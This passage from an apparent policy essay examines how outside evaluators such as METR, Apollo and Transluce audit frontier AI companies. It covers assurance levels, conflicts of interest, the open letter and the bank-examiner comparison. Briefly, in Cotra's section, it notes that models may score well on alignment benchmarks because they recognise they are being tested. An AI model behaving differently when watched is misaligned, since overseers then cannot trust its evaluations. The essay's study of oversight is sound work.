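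Apollo's agreement with OpenAI offers another way to get a statement of use. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a certain monitor covers all internal use of a model, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo has its own proof. An attestation that named the monitor, the model and the dates would be a statement of use, and OpenAI would make it knowing that an evaluator could contradict it. A refusal to attest would also be informative.

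Neither form of outside evaluation covers the products most people use. OpenAI wrote that the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. These assessments will not show whether ChatGPT's answers are watermarked or whether training with prover-verifier games influenced them.

### Frontier AI auditing

Ten months before the pilots, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) described a mature auditing system. It defines frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", plus an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep access to private company information, including model internals, how computing power is allocated, governance records and interviews with staff.

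They want auditors to examine the whole company, not just its products, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has used it. An audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

A reader of an audit report may not be able to tell whether the audit was thorough or superficial. The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

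| Level | Evidence behind the conclusions | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of it supplied by the company, mostly about one system | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and a fuller check of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
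| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out deception that would materially affect the findings | Not yet feasible |

AAL-2 looks like the lowest level at which an auditor could properly confirm that a safeguard is in use. At AAL-1, an auditor can attack a product and find that it refuses, as FAR.AI did for its leaderboard, but has to accept the company's account of which filter did the refusing. Take the invented company from the previous section, with its claim that version 3 of a weapons filter checks every prompt for Model M. An auditor with access to the company's systems could proceed like this:

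1. Obtain the settings that the live servers load, and check that they name version 3 in every product on the list.
2. Compute a hash of the filter on those servers and compare it with the hash of the filter in the company's published tests.
3. Send prompts that should trigger the filter from ordinary customer accounts, then look for each one in the filter's logs.
4. Repeat the third step at times the company cannot predict.

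The second step would have answered a question about Claude Opus 4, whose production filters differed from the ones the public had attacked three months earlier. The third step requires both a customer's account and an insider's view of the logs, so neither journalists nor the company can do it convincingly alone.

A company determined to cheat could still prepare false settings and logs, and only an AAL-4 audit is supposed to rule that out. AAL-2 would probably be enough for most claims, since forging the records would expose the company to serious legal trouble and require many employees to stay silent.

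Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate finding can become misleading within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when one of them changes. Automated checks would monitor the parts that change fastest. For the weapons filter, repeating the third step on a schedule might be enough.

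The current arrangements don't match the levels on the paper's scale exactly, and none is an AAL-2 audit of either company, which is the paper's near-term goal. METR's access at Anthropic is close to what AAL-2 requires, but its first assessment covered one question rather than risks across the company. Apollo's pilot is broader and covers training through internal use, but Apollo relies on OpenAI to choose the material and attest to what staff say. Transluce's arrangement is probably best described as AAL-1 with unusually good access to documents.

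Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain work and influence if companies adopt the proposal. The paper does call for rules that would restrain these organisations, including disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

### Friends, funders and free tokens

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

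The financial ties are less direct. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, the units in which the companies sell use of their models. Gyges notes that these can be worth millions of dollars. The main funders of the foundation Coefficient Giving are investors in Anthropic. The foundation's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR has mostly cut its link with the foundation, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that the foundation had funded. Gyges suspects that this money was meant for METR all along, but admits having no proof.

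Then there is size. METR has told the press that it employs about 35 people, and few of them evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands.

METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, mostly because of evidence that appeared later, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the original report. The November assessment was also awkward for Anthropic.

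These examples show that METR will criticise Anthropic in print, but they can't show what it chose not to pursue, and a small team has to leave most issues unexamined. Gyges makes a stronger case about staff numbers than about motives. Six people could check a list of deployed filters within a few weeks, but they could not monitor a company of thousands.

According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce received 6% of its 2025 revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as donations without conditions. It is now assessing OpenAI, and a sceptic could argue that these donations bias it either towards OpenAI or towards Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Goodfire's position is harder to defend because it is assessing a possible buyer. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have turned the idea down.

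### Claims too vague to check

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, worries instead that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before there is anything precise to verify (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra 2026). Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on it. Such scores are even less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested.

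Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, as scientists do, so that readers can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluator's work. She thinks METR came fairly close in its August report on the Hugging Face incident. The November assessment fell well short because Anthropic removed most of the best evidence.

Her argument is persuasive for a claim such as "the risk is very low". It applies much less to a claim that a certain filter runs on a certain model, because a competent engineer can check whether that is true on a given day. Embedded evaluators have so far concentrated on the harder kind of question, which is understandable because the answers matter more. But they could also settle many of the easier ones.

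When METR's access became public, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Hugging Face may itself become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

### The experts' open letter

More than 100 researchers and evaluators, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed an open letter on 18 September. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, presented it as a call for more independent oversight. 东方财富网's *百余名专家联名呼吁* (2026) stressed the letter's warning that outsiders could hardly carry out credible tests without enough resources, access and protection.

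The letter itself, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), does not say that the signatories lack the means to verify safety. It welcomes the companies' interest in embedded evaluators and sets out what would make the results credible:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
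- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them disagree in public.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Redactions are limited in time and protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding survives them.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, except to customers' data.

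By Transluce's own account, OpenAI's pilots fail the last condition. The ban on publishing results about internal models is also hard to reconcile with the third condition. Goodfire's work may not satisfy the first. Anthropic does better on access, but METR's terms for the November assessment let the company redact "any non-public information", which covers far more than a list of critical interests would.

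But a stricter agreement might not have changed what readers saw. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up its competitors, and much of that information would also count as intellectual property under the letter. There is also a safety argument for the redactions, because a company that publishes how it sped up its research may help others do the same.

Some signatories run or work for evaluators, including Transluce, METR and FAR.AI, so they were partly asking for better terms for themselves. They signed as individuals, and the letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider public transparency.

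### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges finds the comparison absurd, because bank supervisors work for the government, while Anthropic can take away any power METR has.

Gyges is right about power. In the United States, the law entitles examiners to see a bank's records, and the agencies that employ them can fine the bank, order it to change its practices and remove its managers. Lying to an examiner can be a crime, and a bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their questions. METR can work at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic consents. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce end after four months and six weeks respectively, and OpenAI decides whether to renew them.

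Funding is a smaller difference between AI evaluators and bank supervisors than it seems. The agency that supervises America's national banks is funded largely by fees from those banks, but this does little harm to its independence because a bank can't withhold the fees to punish a bad report. AI evaluators could charge compulsory fees on similar terms, which might solve the independence problems created by free tokens and friendly donors.

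Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, whereas METR publishes. METR can apply real pressure only by publishing, so a redaction weakens it more than it would weaken a bank examiner, who can act on a secret finding. A government agency could partly make up for this. The Federal Trade Commission reportedly plans to seek information from METR, which might give officials evidence that Anthropic kept out of the public report.

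### The White House accord and common standards

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Either a six-week pilot or a permanent team with full access would satisfy that wording. OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thought this was plausibly true, but noticed that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. The accord is self-regulation, so a company that let its evaluators' contracts lapse would mainly risk embarrassment.

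Evaluators have started to write their own rules. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and requires each evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce will use it to document the conditions at OpenAI. A shared format would make it easier to compare companies' terms, but evaluators who need a company's permission for access have little power to insist on one.

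Brundage and colleagues want a standards body with more authority, modelled on the board Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of American public companies. The new body would be a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", and its standards would need the government's final approval. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would discourage companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Governments could also refuse to buy AI systems from developers that had not passed an audit, and the paper recommends especially strict requirements in health and defence.

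Such a body would need something definite for auditors to check. It could start by requiring every developer to keep a dated list of the safeguards running on each model, both in internal use and in products, and to give an accredited auditor access to the matching logs.
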